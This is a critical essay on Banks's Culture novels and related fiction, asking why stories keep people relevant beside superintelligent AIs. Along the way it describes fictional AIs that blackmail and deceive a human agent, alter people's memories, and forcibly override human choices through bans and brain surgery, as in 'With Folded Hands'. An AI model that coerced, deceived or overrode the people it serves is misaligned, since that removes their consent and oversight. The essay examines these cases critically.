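Banks let his AIs stay, so he had to decide what people would do alongside them. By the time of the novels, the Culture is about nine thousand years old. *A few notes on The Culture* (1994) gives its population as thirty trillion, spread thinly across the galaxy. Most people live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that orbit a star. They have no money, because machines too simple to suffer make whatever people want. They have manners instead of laws, live for up to four centuries and can switch off pain.

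Minds run the Orbitals and the starships. A ship doesn't need the people aboard, and Banks describes their status as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Citizens can vote on any issue that anyone raises, but machines usually carry out the decisions, while people take turns as go-betweens. Even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. In an interview with the magazine Structo (2010), Banks called the Culture "a Mind-run society" and said he wouldn't be surprised if the Minds also schemed behind the scenes.

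If a plague broke out on an Orbital, the Mind in charge would presumably cure it before most residents had heard of it. Banks therefore makes his human characters matter by sending them to places where the Minds are not in charge.

### Boring to write and read about

Banks told The Courier that "you can't write an interesting novel about a utopia". In 2008 he told io9 that life in the Culture was wonderful, but that books which said only that would "induce nothing but yawns". He could have written a campus novel about anguished relationships on an Orbital, but he thought it would bore both him and his readers. He told Structo that he would happily live in the Culture and was proud of having invented lava rafting for its citizens, but that "writing about people having fun is incredibly boring". In 2011 he told Conyers that tens of trillions of people and machines having a brilliant time would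 be dull "to write and read about", so he concentrated on the edges.

In Time's *Iain Banks* (2008), the interviewer recalled the novelist Larry Niven's complaint that he had invented so much advanced technology that his characters no longer had any problems. Banks admitted to the same difficulty. He said it was one reason many Culture stories take place on the "barbarous peripheries", or during wars, when much of the technology isn't working properly. He added that mobile phones were already causing a small version of this difficulty for mainstream novelists.

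Banks told Strange Horizons that in the 1970s, before he invented the Culture, he had an idea for a supremely able warrior called Zakalwe and wanted him to be on the side of the good guys. He invented the Culture to be Zakalwe's employer and expected to use it only once. Boredom with utopia therefore explains why he stayed at the borders for the rest of the series, but not why he started there.

### Where the novels go

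Two parts of the Culture appear often in the stories. Contact finds and studies other civilisations and sometimes interferes with them. Special Circumstances, a small section of Contact, is the secret service and does the work the rest of the Culture would rather not think about.

*Consider Phlebas* (1987) was the first Culture novel published, though Norman notes in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’* that it was the third Banks wrote. It takes place during a war between the Culture and the Idirans, a religious empire. The main character, Horza, is a shape-changing mercenary who fights for the Idirans because he despises the Culture for handing itself over to machines. Both sides want a Mind that has hidden in tunnels under a dead planet. A far more powerful species guards the planet and lets almost nobody land, so neither side can send a fleet to collect the Mind.

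*The Player of Games* (1988) opens on an Orbital, where Jernau Gurgeh, a famous player of board games, is bored. He complains that the Culture's players have nothing to bet with. Contact sends him to the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that awards rank, up to the throne itself, according to how well people play an enormously complicated game. Gurgeh plays so well that the empire collapses.

In *Use of Weapons* (1990), Zakalwe, who was born outside the Culture, fights in other people's wars for Special Circumstances. *Inversions* (1998) comes closest to the plague example, because one of its two main characters is a doctor at a roughly medieval court. Readers can work out that she comes from the Culture, though the assistant who narrates her story can't. No Mind appears, so the king's health depends on her.

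*In conversation with Andrew J Wilson* (2008) includes Banks's outline of the plot of *Matter* (2008). After a king's murder, one of his sons stays at home, unaware that he is in danger, while the other, who saw the murder, flees to find their sister, an agent of Special Circumstances. The siblings grew up in a roughly feudal society inside a Shellworld, a hollow planet with many inhabited levels. People there know that far more advanced aliens surround them. Banks told io9 that such people may have more rewarding lives because "they've still got important stuff they can accomplish", whereas the Culture has nothing of substance left to win.

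### One citizen in ten thousand

Banks calls Contact "only a very small part" of the Culture and says that it "no more typifies its host than an armed service does a peaceful state". The average citizen rarely meets a Contact ship. Banks doesn't give Contact's size, but even if it had three billion people, more than a third of Earth's present population, that would be only one citizen in 10,000. If he had picked a citizen at random as the hero of each of the ten Culture books, the chance that even one of them worked for Contact would have been about 1 in 1,000. Yet Contact plays a large part in nearly all the books.

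The novels give a skewed picture of the Culture through a selection effect, since they cover only the parts of it that make good stories. A reader who took them as a fair sample would conclude that the Culture is usually at war or plotting something, and that its people are mostly spies who often die violently. Someone who knew Britain only from James Bond films would make a similar mistake.

The same reader would also overestimate how much people matter in the Culture. In the novels, one man can bring down an empire by playing a game, but nothing depends on whether the other thirty trillion citizens win their games. The novels therefore make the Culture look more dangerous, and its people more important, than Banks meant them to be.

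### The urge not to feel useless

Banks gives an in-story reason for this activity at the borders. He thinks people hate to feel either exploited or useless. Citizens who have got rid of hunger, disease and fear would find it slightly empty just to enjoy themselves, so they need Contact's good works "to let them feel vicariously useful". The Minds, by contrast, want to experience and understand a galaxy they have hardly explored.

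This motive is believable. A football supporter can be happy for a week about a goal he did nothing to score, and people are often proud of what their country's doctors do abroad. The motive also works better than Banks's other suggestion, that the Culture can let people supervise its factories as much or as little as they want. A supervisor who learned that his job existed only because he wanted one would probably soon stop feeling useful. Contact's work is different because the people it helps really are in trouble.

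In *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), the philosopher Joseph Heath gives a less flattering explanation. He argues that through most of history, cultures spread because they helped societies feed, defend and govern themselves. Once machines do all that, cultures can compete only on how good they are at spreading, much as a chain letter survives by getting people to copy it. Meanwhile, people no longer have work, only hobbies. Hobbies are fun, but Heath thinks they can't give a life meaning, because giving one up would make no difference. Much the same is true of a doctor who works on a cure that pharmacies already stock.

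According to Heath, people in this situation often find meaning in freedom itself, and then in bringing it to others. Contact gives the Culture's citizens that mission. It is also how the Culture reproduces, because Contact helps the side that shares the Culture's values to win. This explains why the Idirans were wrong to expect a society of pleasure-seekers to give up quickly. Its citizens were defending the one thing that gave their lives a purpose, and the war took 851.4 billion lives. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg, who absorb every society they meet in *Star Trek*, except that Banks gets his readers to sympathise with the Culture.

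Heath is convincing about why the Culture wants to interfere, but he probably exaggerates how far it copies itself. Banks wrote that Contact tries not to turn other civilisations into miniature versions of the Culture, and that the Culture doesn't encourage immigration because doing so looks too much like colonialism. Heath could reply that people who spread their own values seldom think they are doing so. He quotes a character in *Use of Weapons* who suspects that the Culture wants every civilisation to let machines run it.

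Heath's own test is a bigger problem for him. If an activity has meaning only when giving it up would change something, then Contact gives meaning only to the few people who work for it, and perhaps not to all of them. If a man on an Orbital stopped taking pride in Contact, nothing would change. Contact gives the great majority only a feeling of usefulness, which may be enough to keep them happy but doesn't make them more relevant.

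### Why a passing ship doesn't cure the plague

Suppose the plague breaks out on a planet beyond the Culture's borders. The border alone won't keep the doctor relevant, because the Minds can cross it. Contact's largest ships have Minds of their own, and Banks says that each ship can do anything that can be done anywhere in the Culture, so one of them could presumably end the plague in an afternoon. The Culture's borders are only political, unlike those between Vinge's Zones, so Banks needs another reason for the Minds to hold back.

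Banks has several reasons why the Culture might not already have helped a planet. It may not have found the planet yet, since the galaxy is large and the Culture is thinly spread. Another power may object, as the Idirans would. In *Matter*, several more advanced species stand between the Shellworld's people and the Culture, which can't simply bypass them. These reasons work well because they don't require the Minds to be any less kind or clever. Contact may also fear that open help would do more harm than good, which is plausible for a revolution but much less so for a vaccine.

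The weakest reason concerns Earth. Banks told Conyers that the Culture discovered it in 1977 and has left it alone as part of a control group, in an experiment on whether interference does any good. Doctors withhold a treatment from a control group only while they don't know whether it works, and they stop a trial early if the treated patients are clearly doing better. The Culture has been interfering for most of nine thousand years and claims to have become very good at it. Even if the effects of an intervention take centuries to measure, it is hard to believe that the Minds still need to let people on Earth die of malaria to find out whether interference helps.

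Even where the Minds do decide to act, they often send a human being, which needs an explanation of its own.

### Easier to write about an empire

Other writers who invent a comfortable society also tend to set their stories outside it. *Star Trek*'s Federation has abolished poverty on Earth, but the original series is set elsewhere, among strangers. The show had an internal guide for its writers and directors, which D. C. Fontana expanded in 1967, according to the fan-written wiki Memory Alpha. Asked what Earth is like in that century, the guide answers that "we'll never take a story back there", as quoted in a post in the forum thread *Star Trek TOS ....ships forbidden to return to Earth?* The same poster says the producers wanted to avoid trouble with the network's censors, so the reason may not have been that Earth was dull. *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* (1993–99) takes place on a space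 station at the Federation's edge, and when it visits Earth for a two-part story in 1996, the planet is under threat of invasion.

Neal Asher's Polity novels are closer to Banks's, because AIs govern the Polity. Much of *The Line of Polity* (2003) takes place on Masada, a planet just outside the Polity's border, where a brutal theocracy rules and people have tyrants to fight.

The novelist and historian Ada Palmer suggests another reason for such settings in *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026), a conversation with the writer Ken Liu and Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute. "Empire is easy to write about," she says, because a few characters hold the power. She says a republic with dozens of interlocking offices is much harder to write about, and gives fiction about the European Union as an example of the difficulty.

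Palmer's point about fiction in general also explains something about Banks that boredom doesn't. Gurgeh can bring down Azad because so much of its power rests with an emperor whom one man can beat at a game. To change the Culture's policy, he would have to persuade trillions of voters, or the Minds. Even if life in the Culture is full of disagreement, a foreign empire gives a single person more chance to change things. Special Circumstances also puts great power into a few hands, which makes it as useful to a novelist as an emperor. By the same logic, a writer who stayed inside the Culture would do best to write about the Minds, as Banks largely does in *Excession* (1996).

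### Critics at the border

In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), the critic Alan Jacobs calls the Culture a liberal utopia with "dark places". He compares Special Circumstances to the closet in Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child. He also compares the Culture's foreign policy to that of George W. Bush, whom Banks detested.

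The Omelas comparison is unfair in one respect. The city's happiness depends on the child's suffering, but nobody has to suffer to keep the Culture comfortable. Banks told Strange Horizons that anyone searching the Culture for its downtrodden masses would find none. He granted that at its worst the Culture resembles a lady of the manor taking baskets of food to the village, but said the lady may be partly responsible for the villagers' poverty, whereas the Culture didn't create the misery it tries to relieve.

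In a subtler version of the argument, Jacobs says that even happy people may need suffering elsewhere to give their lives meaning. He concludes that "Utopia requires enemies", which goes too far, because needing people to help is different from needing enemies. A doctor who loves her work needs patients, but she doesn't hope for a plague. If suffering in the galaxy ever ended, the Culture's citizens would lose their vicarious usefulness and might be unhappy about it, but nothing in the novels suggests they would start a war to get it back.

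Jacobs also notices that the Minds of Special Circumstances are often taken by surprise. Their worst mistake, revealed in *Look to Windward* (2000), is secret meddling that sets off a civil war and kills billions. Banks told Strange Horizons that this was a nearly unique failure. Readers can't tell from the novels whether he is right, because a mission that goes exactly as planned is unlikely to make a novel. The war shows that the Minds can be disastrously wrong, but not how often they are. The Culture claims to have statistics showing that interference works, but Banks never had to produce them, so readers can't use them to check.

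Paul Graham Raven began rereading all of Banks's science fiction in November 2026, with Jacobs's essay as his guide. In *cultural critique commencing*, he says he had wondered for years how left-wing fans and free-market technology magnates could both admire the Culture. He suggests that if the Culture is really a liberal utopia, the two groups are closer to each other than they would like to think. He finds that few writers show the "ragged edges and underbellies" of a utopia as thoroughly as Banks does, and says that readers have to ignore a lot to see the Culture as something to aspire to.

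Raven's method makes the selection effect more important. He wants to judge the Culture by the fiction's words, independently of what Banks believed. But much of the evidence that ordinary life there is peaceful comes from Banks's essay and interviews. Without them, readers mostly see the edges, which Banks chose because things go wrong there. Raven is entitled to ignore an author's assurances, since a writer can call his utopia delightful without showing it. But he would then have to rely heavily on the fairly small part of the fiction set inside the Culture.

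Some of that material is troubling. The Minds designed the Culture's language, Marain, to shape how its speakers think, and Jacobs notes that Gurgeh's personality changes when he spends most of his time speaking the language of Azad. Jacobs also finds that some things remain scarce within the Culture. Gurgeh cheats to get a perfect win nobody has managed before, and he wants a woman who doesn't want him. These details suggest that an interesting novel about people inside the Culture was possible after all, even though none of them amounts to oppression.

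The border is arguably a fair test because some values are easy to hold at home. In a 1994 episode of *Deep Space Nine*, the station's commander, Benjamin Sisko, complains that people on Earth look out of the window and see paradise, and that it's easy to be a saint there. Tolerance is likewise easy on an Orbital where everyone has enough and nobody can do much harm. Readers can see how the Culture treats strangers only at the border. In Azad, the Culture has to choose between leaving other people alone and stopping their cruelty, and readers learn which it cares about more.

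The Culture's border is a poor place to find out whether people can live well among minds so much greater than their own. Gurgeh, in *The Player of Games*, could tell us something about that, since he was unhappy in the Culture before he left and returns years later having seen a much worse society. But Banks ends the novel a few pages after bringing him home to his Orbital.

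## Why the Culture's Minds and other fictional AIs recruit people

Gurgeh isn't the only person the Minds send to do a job they could apparently do better themselves. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), Banks gives the most flattering explanation: a few people, called Referers, are as good at the job as the Minds. Reactor's *The Culture Reread* (2018) quotes the novel as saying that thirty or forty of the Culture's eighteen trillion citizens have the "unusual ability to forecast and assess on a par with a well-informed Mind". At that rate, a planet with Earth's present population would have about a 1 in 60 chance of containing one.

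Fal 'Ngeestra, the Referer we meet, has broken her leg climbing a mountain, and the Culture brings her problems while she recovers. The latest concerns the lost Mind that Horza is trying to reach for the Idirans. She asks how much its capture would matter, and a drone named Jase tells her the Minds expect it to lengthen the war by three to seven months. She rules out attacking the planet where the Mind is hiding, as any competent general could have done, because that would anger the powerful species that guards it. She then asks for time to think.

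Reactor's reviewer doubts that the Minds need to consult Fal. They may do it because a human point of view gives them something no machine could arrive at, or for the same reason people give a dog a chew toy. Fal herself wonders whether the Minds watched her lie injured on the mountain and left her there to convince her that they weren't watching.

Banks had never much liked the idea of Referers. In GamesRadar+'s *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two*, a reader asked why they had disappeared from the later books. Banks replied that they were one of his "weaker inventions", and that after thousands of years of AI the idea that the machines couldn't do the Referers' work themselves "is silly". He added that, within the story, the Minds have got better at forecasting and no longer need them. This is believable because the Minds had been studying how the Referers did it.

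### Blackmailing a games player

Gurgeh is brilliant at games, but only by human standards, so the Culture needs some other reason to send him to Azad. It works hard to get him there. As Horová recounts in *The State at Play* (2022), a drone from Special Circumstances first shows him a hologram of the Azad board in his living room, and he turns the mission down. Then Mawhrin-Skel, a bad-tempered drone that Special Circumstances has apparently thrown out for its unstable personality, helps him cheat to get a perfect win and records him doing it. The drone threatens to release the recording unless he goes to Azad and gets it its old job back.

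The voyage takes two years, and the ship teaches Gurgeh to play Azad on the way. About 12,000 people enter the main tournament, many of whom have studied the game all their lives. Another drone, the fussy Flere-Imsaho, goes with him as translator and adviser. When Gurgeh is about to lose one match and has more or less accepted it, the drone takes him round the slums of the capital, where he sees people dying in the gutters, and he goes back and plays better than he ever has.

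In the final, Gurgeh faces the emperor, Nicosar. Without telling Gurgeh, the drone Flere-Imsaho has warned Nicosar that the Culture will invade if Nicosar loses. When Nicosar starts to lose, his men set the castle on fire and he tries to shoot Gurgeh. The drone deflects the shot, which kills the emperor, and later refuses to say whether this was an accident. The empire collapses without any more help from the Culture. Readers learn in the last lines that Flere-Imsaho was Mawhrin-Skel all along, but Gurgeh never finds out. As TV Tropes points out, Special Circumstances had planted the drone to make sure Gurgeh went.

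A ship that can teach Gurgeh to play Azad could presumably beat him at it, but the Culture sends him because of who he is. According to *The Player of Games by Iain M. Banks* (2010), a review of the novel, the Culture has concluded that attacking the empire would only kill people and make the survivors resent their conquerors more than their old oppressors. But the Azadians believe their game shows who is fit to rule. If a machine beat the emperor, they could dismiss the result, as we would if a motorbike won a footrace. They can't so easily dismiss a man who wins with his pieces arranged, as the review notes, into something like the Culture itself, a network without leaders.

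This is a good reason to send a person, but Banks weakens it. Imperial officials let Gurgeh keep playing only after he agrees to help them fake reports that he has lost, so the public never learns how well he did. His victory can discredit the game only among the few who know he won, and the emperor's death may have done as much as his defeat to bring the empire down.

The plan also depends on Gurgeh's play being his own, yet Special Circumstances never asks for his informed consent. It blackmails him into going and then manages his mood when he flags. He is indispensable to the plot, but more as a performer to be managed than as a partner.

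### A warrior for the good guys

Zakalwe, the mercenary in *Use of Weapons*, knows that he works for the Culture. Banks invented the Culture to be Zakalwe's employer, and called him a "tragic, ruthless, sentimental, multiply flawed character" in Publishers Weekly's *The Broadest of Canvases* (2012). In the Strange Horizons interview with Roberts (2014), he described Zakalwe's job as the Culture's "dirty but justified work". The Culture has to hire an outsider for it because a utopia produces few warriors.

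In the novel's main story, a Special Circumstances agent named Diziet Sma has to find Zakalwe and persuade him to take another job. War is threatening a star cluster, and a retired politician, Tsoldrin Beychae, might be able to prevent it if someone persuaded him to return to public life. Zakalwe once worked with Beychae, who trusts him. In return, Zakalwe wants to meet a woman named Livueta, because he wants her to forgive him for something terrible he did before the Culture found him.

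The Culture has machines that can fight better than Zakalwe. Sma travels with a drone, Skaffen-Amtiskaw, which is faster and more accurate than he is. In one chapter it kills a band of armed raiders within moments, to her horror. But the drone can't replace Zakalwe as Beychae's old friend. It couldn't easily replace him as a general either. Banks once told Conyers to picture a drone as a sarcastic suitcase, and soldiers in a backward army would be slow to take orders from something like that.

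The arrangement is harder to reconcile with the Minds' benevolence. They take a man whom guilt has nearly destroyed and keep sending him back to war. In one campaign he is close to winning when Sma tells him that his side was supposed to lose. In GamesRadar+'s *From The Archives*, Banks said he didn't accept that people ever have to do bad things to achieve good ones, and that he would like the Culture to live up to this principle better than it does.

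### A man who is right without knowing why

Asimov's *Foundation's Edge* (1982) also relies on special intuition. Golan Trevize, a politician from the Foundation, a rising power, is drawn to Gaia, a planet where people, animals and even rocks share one mind. He arrives in time for a confrontation over the galaxy's future. The Foundation could build a galactic empire by force. The Second Foundation, a secret group whose members can influence minds, could guide an empire from behind the scenes. Or Gaia could slowly extend its shared mind to every living thing in the galaxy, forming what it calls Galaxia.

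Gaia asks Trevize to choose, because he has a gift for reaching the right conclusion on too little evidence. He chooses Galaxia. Gaia isn't an AI, but Trevize learns in the sequel, *Foundation and Earth* (1986), that the robot Daneel founded it and has been waiting for somebody like him.

It is hard to explain how Trevize's gift could work. He may be picking up clues too subtle for him to put into words, in which case a much greater mind should be able to find them too. Or he may just have been lucky so far, in which case nobody has reason to trust his next guess. The remaining possibility is that he has some power that no amount of thinking can match, like Luke Skywalker's with the Force. Even then, Gaia could know this only from his record, which includes no earlier decision about the fate of a galaxy. Trevize himself doesn't know why he was right, and spends the whole sequel trying to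 find out.

Asimov supplies a second, better reason. Gaia lives by a version of the First Law of Robotics that protects all life, so it won't force its own future on everybody else and needs a free human being to decide. It leaves Trevize's mind alone so that the decision remains his. But this gives Galaxia a very weak mandate. Gaia is one of the three contenders, yet it picks the judge, who rules in its favour, and nobody consults the people of the galaxy's millions of inhabited worlds. Afterwards Gaia adjusts the memories of the other two sides' leaders so that they go home satisfied.

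### A number and nothing else

In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–16), set in present-day New York, the recruiter is an AI called the Machine. Harold Finch, a reclusive programmer, built it for the US government to find terrorists by monitoring the country's cameras, phones and email. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government ignores as irrelevant. Finch hires John Reese, a former CIA agent, to prevent them. The Machine gives the two men the Social Security number of someone who may be either the victim or the killer.

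The author obviously limits the Machine to a bare number to give Reese a mystery to solve each week. In the story, Finch imposed the limit because he feared what officials might do with all its information, and he wanted people to decide what should happen to the person whose number came up. His reasons make the limit much easier to believe than the unexplained limits on the *Enterprise* computer.

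The Machine also has no body. Finch programmed it to erase its memories every night, so in the second season it sets up a company under a false name and hires office workers to type the memories back in from printouts. The workers don't know what they are typing. The Machine needs them only for the typing, which a robot could do instead.

"Death Benefit" (2014) gives people a more important part, because the outcome depends on what they are willing to do. The Machine sends the team the number of a congressman who is about to help a rival AI, Samaritan, gain access to the government's surveillance feeds. They gradually realize that it may want them to kill him. Finch refuses, the congressman lives, and Samaritan goes online and hunts the team for most of the remaining episodes. The Machine may well have been right about the consequences of letting him live.

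### Which reasons would hold for a real superintelligence

In these stories, AIs recruit people for five reasons: special intuition, physical presence, deniability, legitimacy or consent, and company. A real superintelligence might have some of these needs, but it could meet most of them without people.

A Mind would have very little use for human intuition. If Fal forecasts better than a Mind, the writer has made the Mind less capable without saying so. Her advantage also wouldn't last, because a Mind could very quickly record her forecasts, check them against events and look for whatever she is responding to.

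Whether an AI needs people to act for it physically depends on how good its robots are. In present-day New York, an AI without robots needs somebody to go through a door. The Culture's Minds don't, because they can use artificial bodies that pass for human, such as Hippinse, a ship's body that appears to be a human traveller in Banks's *Matter*. Asimov's robot Daneel passes for human for thousands of years. Once a setting contains robots like these, its AIs need another reason to risk a person's life.

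Deniability is a slightly better reason to recruit people. If the locals catch Zakalwe, the Culture can truthfully say that he is a mercenary from somewhere else. But he can also talk, change sides or ask for more money. A superintelligence could probably arrange an untraceable accident, or build a machine that looked like somebody else's. A benevolent one should also be uncomfortable about needing deniability, since people mostly want it for things they would be ashamed of.

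Company is a harder reason to judge, because it depends on what the AI likes. Banks told Conyers that people in a way give the Minds "a reason to live and something to do". In The Courier's *Author Iain M Banks on latest Culture novel Surface Detail*, he compared the Minds to Greek gods who "enjoy playing with the humans' lives", which sounds less friendly. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, sees almost all of the dependence as that of people on the Minds. Citizens carry a pen-shaped terminal that connects them to the Minds, and if a citizen falls off a cliff, the terminal can relay his scream in time for a drone to catch him. Leach also quotes Banks as saying that the Culture's AIs are designed to find existence rewarding, so they presumably wouldn't despair if the people left.

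Wanting human company explains why a Mind would fill a ship with passengers, but not why it would send them into danger or let the fate of an empire depend on one of them. The motive better explains why a story needs a specific human when the AI cares about particular people. In *Excession*, a ship called the *Sleeper Service* wants Special Circumstances to bring it a diplomat so that he can make peace with his former lover, who has lived aboard for forty years. The ship needs the man himself because a convincing copy would be no use to her.

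Legitimacy is the strongest reason for these AIs to recruit people. Beychae listens to Zakalwe because they have a history together, and the Azadian court takes Gurgeh's victory seriously because he is a person. Special Circumstances could build a robot that looked exactly like either man, and this might work until someone found out. If the Azadians discovered that a machine had beaten their emperor, they would rightly feel cheated. An AI that was honest as well as kind wouldn't want to rely on such a trick.

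One weakness of relying on legitimacy to keep people relevant is that it may require their presence but not much thought. A president who signs whatever the AI puts in front of her gives it a kind of legitimacy, but she has little effect on the outcome. She matters only if she might say no and the AI would accept it. By this standard Finch matters a great deal and Gurgeh rather less. Trevize is free to refuse, but the galaxy he speaks for never appointed him.

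The AI's need for legitimacy also wouldn't keep the doctor busy in the plague example. Sick people will accept a vaccine from almost anyone they trust, and few would care whether a human had discovered it. The AI might need her to vouch for the vaccine in a frightened village or ask her patients for consent, but it wouldn't need her to spend a month in the laboratory.

### People who need to be needed

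Yudkowsky thinks that finding jobs for people doesn't solve the problem. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he complains that the lion in Narnia takes over the role of main character, mainly to introduce the same complaint about the Culture's Minds. He asks readers to imagine having everything the Culture offers, including its wealth, health and freedom, but without any Minds "around to usurp the role of main character", and suspects that most of us would prefer this.

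Yudkowsky argues that even perfectly behaved Minds would leave people with too little to do, so the problem would remain even if better laws stopped the Minds from meddling, as an imaginary opponent proposes. Games in the Culture have no lasting consequences. People ask a Mind how to get what they want instead of working it out, and they don't seem to get any cleverer in four centuries of life. In his view the humans "need to be needed", but the Minds don't need them. Working for Contact can't make up for all this, since it gives people "cute little roles that any Mind could do better in a flash", and rescuing others stops being a purpose once everybody is safe.

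He generally advises either keeping superintelligences out of the areas where people compete, or creating new people who wouldn't mind being overshadowed. For the people already alive, he would start with a superintelligence that has no consciousness and so isn't a character. People could then grow more intelligent at their own pace, perhaps eventually becoming something like Minds, before deciding what other beings to create.

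A commenter on the essay objected that among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind at once, and everybody else will then have a superintelligent neighbour after all. The AI could make that person wait until the others were ready, but the commenter thought this an odd moral reason for restricting someone's intelligence. Another reader defended the Culture by pointing out that a handful of its people always make the right decision and that it greatly respects them. These people are the Referers, and Banks's own verdict on them refutes this defence.

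Making the superintelligence unconscious leaves a more basic problem, because it would cure the plague as quickly as a conscious one. The doctor might feel less overshadowed, since people seldom envy a calculator, but her work would still make no difference. Yudkowsky deals with this better in his essay on improving the world's rules, published soon afterwards, where he proposes that the AI stop intervening rather than that it lack consciousness.

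Being a main character may also not matter very much. Most people alive today have no noticeable effect on history and don't seem to mind. A nurse in Leeds is unlikely to appear in a history of the twenty-first century, but if she stays at home, her patients have a worse day. On an Orbital they wouldn't, because a machine would look after them at least as well. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when it concerns this smaller loss, of no longer being needed by other people, which would affect nearly everyone.

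Banks gave something like an answer in 2011, though he was talking to Conyers about his books in general and not replying to Yudkowsky. He thought people shouldn't bother to compete with machines and should "concentrate on being human". He explained that people in the Culture don't turn themselves into Minds because machines built from scratch would always be better at that sort of thing, so after a phase of trying everything, most people went back to being recognisably human. He took the same view of art, telling Roberts that people in the Culture make it because they enjoy it, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know almost any Mind could do it better.

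This is a sensible answer for much of ordinary life. A man who cooks dinner for his friends doesn't stop because there is a better restaurant down the road, and his friends don't want him to. The answer works less well for Gurgeh, who had every opportunity to concentrate on being human and was miserable. Horová quotes the critic Simone Caroti, who argues that the Culture has made life so safe that both living and playing games lose their point. Banks could fairly reply that Gurgeh is one man among trillions, and that a contented player would have been an unlikely subject for a novel.

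The passage from *Consider Phlebas* that Yudkowsky quotes is harder for Banks to explain away. The narrator calls good works the Culture's "sole justification" for the comfortable life its people lead. If being human were enough to occupy them, they would not seem to need a justification.

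## With Folded Hands, The Machine Stops and WALL-E, where complete care is ruin

A writer can also leave the machine in the story, free to act and devoted to people, and make its devotion the danger. The human characters then have plenty to do, because they have to escape the machine. This changes the second of the four conditions. The machine looks after people constantly, but it tries to secure only part of what is good for them and sacrifices the rest.

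Each of the best-known stories of this kind portrays a particular machine with a particular fault, though readers often take the stories to show that any machine that did everything for people would ruin them.

### A bed of the wrong size

In *The Machine Stops* (1909), the English novelist E. M. Forster describes a future in which people live underground, each alone in a six-sided room like a cell in a beehive. A woman named Vashti has buttons for food, music, clothing, literature and baths. When she says she feels unwell, an apparatus drops from the ceiling, takes her temperature and gives her medicine. She knows several thousand people and talks to them through a glowing plate, but she goes months without meeting anyone face to face. Her bed is too big for her, but beds are the same size all over the world, and offering another size would mean altering too much of the Machine.

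Vashti's son Kuno lives on the other side of the world and wants to see her "not through the Machine". She makes the two-day flight with the blinds mostly down, because the Himalayas, the Caucasus and Greece give her no ideas. When she swerves away from a sunbeam, an attendant puts out a hand to steady her. She is outraged, because people no longer touch one another.

Kuno tells her that people think they have abolished space, when they have only abolished their sense of it. He regained his own by walking up and down the railway platform outside his room until he was tired. He learned that "near" means a place he can reach quickly on foot. He then exercised his arms until he could climb an old ventilation shaft, and reached the surface in time to see the hills of Wessex at dusk. The Mending Apparatus, which repairs the Machine, sent long white worms to drag him back down.

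The society in "The Machine Stops" kills babies who look likely to grow strong, on the grounds that an athlete would be unhappy underground. A kind machine would instead give them somewhere to exercise. The society also refuses to let Kuno become a father because he isn't the type the Machine wants to pass on.

The Machine eventually fails because nobody alive understands the whole Machine. Its designers left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion. The first sign of trouble is a gasping noise in the music. Vashti complains to a committee, which promises to forward her complaint, and in time she hears the gasp as part of the melody. People also get used to mouldy artificial fruit, stinking bath water and a poetry machine whose rhymes have gone wrong, but not to sleeping without beds. When the beds stop arriving, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus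 itself needs mending. The authorities ask the people of Sumatra to learn how the central power station in France works. Then communications fail, the light and air begin to go, and the people underground die. Only some exiles on the surface, whom everyone had believed dead, are left to carry on.

Forster wrote in 1947 that *The Machine Stops* was a reaction to "one of the earlier heavens of H. G. Wells". Critics usually suppose he meant *A Modern Utopia* (1905). If so, he was responding to only one side of Wells's work, because Wells had already shown in *The Time Machine* (1895) how people grew small, weak and stupid after their ancestors made life too safe.

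Forster's Machine is barely a mind, since it can't work out what is wrong with itself and human committees speak for it. A superintelligence would have noticed and fixed the trouble in the Mending Apparatus long before Vashti noticed it in the music. The collapse is therefore a warning about depending on something that nobody understands. Vashti's life before the collapse, when she sometimes asks for euthanasia after a lecture goes badly, is better evidence against complete care, because she is badly off even while everything works.

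### To serve and obey, and guard men from harm

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in Campbell's magazine, *Astounding Science Fiction*, in 1947, has a much cleverer machine. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers, finds a new shop full of slim black robots called humanoids, all controlled by one central brain on the planet Wing IV. They follow a rule they call the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." This rule makes help compulsory, unlike the later *Star Trek* rule of the same name, which forbids interfering with other civilizations.

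The humanoids start with Underhill's livelihood. They ask him to sign his business over to them, and he answers that he would rather run it himself and take care of his own family. A humanoid tells him this is impossible, since people no longer need to look after themselves. He is so upset that he runs a red light on his way home. A humanoid stops him instead of a policeman and says that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver.

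The later prohibitions follow in the same way. Saws and kitchen knives can cut people, so the humanoids forbid people to use them. Research can lead to dangerous discoveries, so they stop it. They also won't let anyone commit suicide.

Early in "With Folded Hands", Underhill mends a screen door with a hammer and nails, and whistles happily as he finishes. Suppose an evening's carpentry carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious cut. A sensible guardian would weigh that risk against his pleasure in the work. The humanoids understand their order as a command to prevent harm, so they give his pleasure no weight, and any risk above zero is enough reason to take away his hammer. Since nearly everything people do carries some risk, the humanoids end up forbidding nearly everything.

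The humanoids' motto also tells them to obey, but they put safety first. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* points out that the motto makes the same basic points as Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which also rank protecting people above obeying them. Yet Asimov's Machines, which follow those laws, conceal their power to spare people's pride. They count the misery of being managed as a harm and change their own behaviour to prevent it, whereas the humanoids treat it as a fault in the person. According to Troynovant, if someone can't bear their protection, the humanoids use brain surgery to remove his urge to resist and his memory of resisting.

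Underhill's lodger, an old man named Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. One of his earlier discoveries had led to a war that destroyed his planet, so he built machines that would protect people and that no human could tamper with. He and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' central brain with a long-distance beam, but fail, and the humanoids take Sledge away for surgery. He comes back cheerful. Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands* gives the explanation that a tumour had made him believe he created the humanoids. Underhill hurriedly says that he is perfectly happy too and needs no operation. He rides home with his hands folded, because there is nothing left to do.

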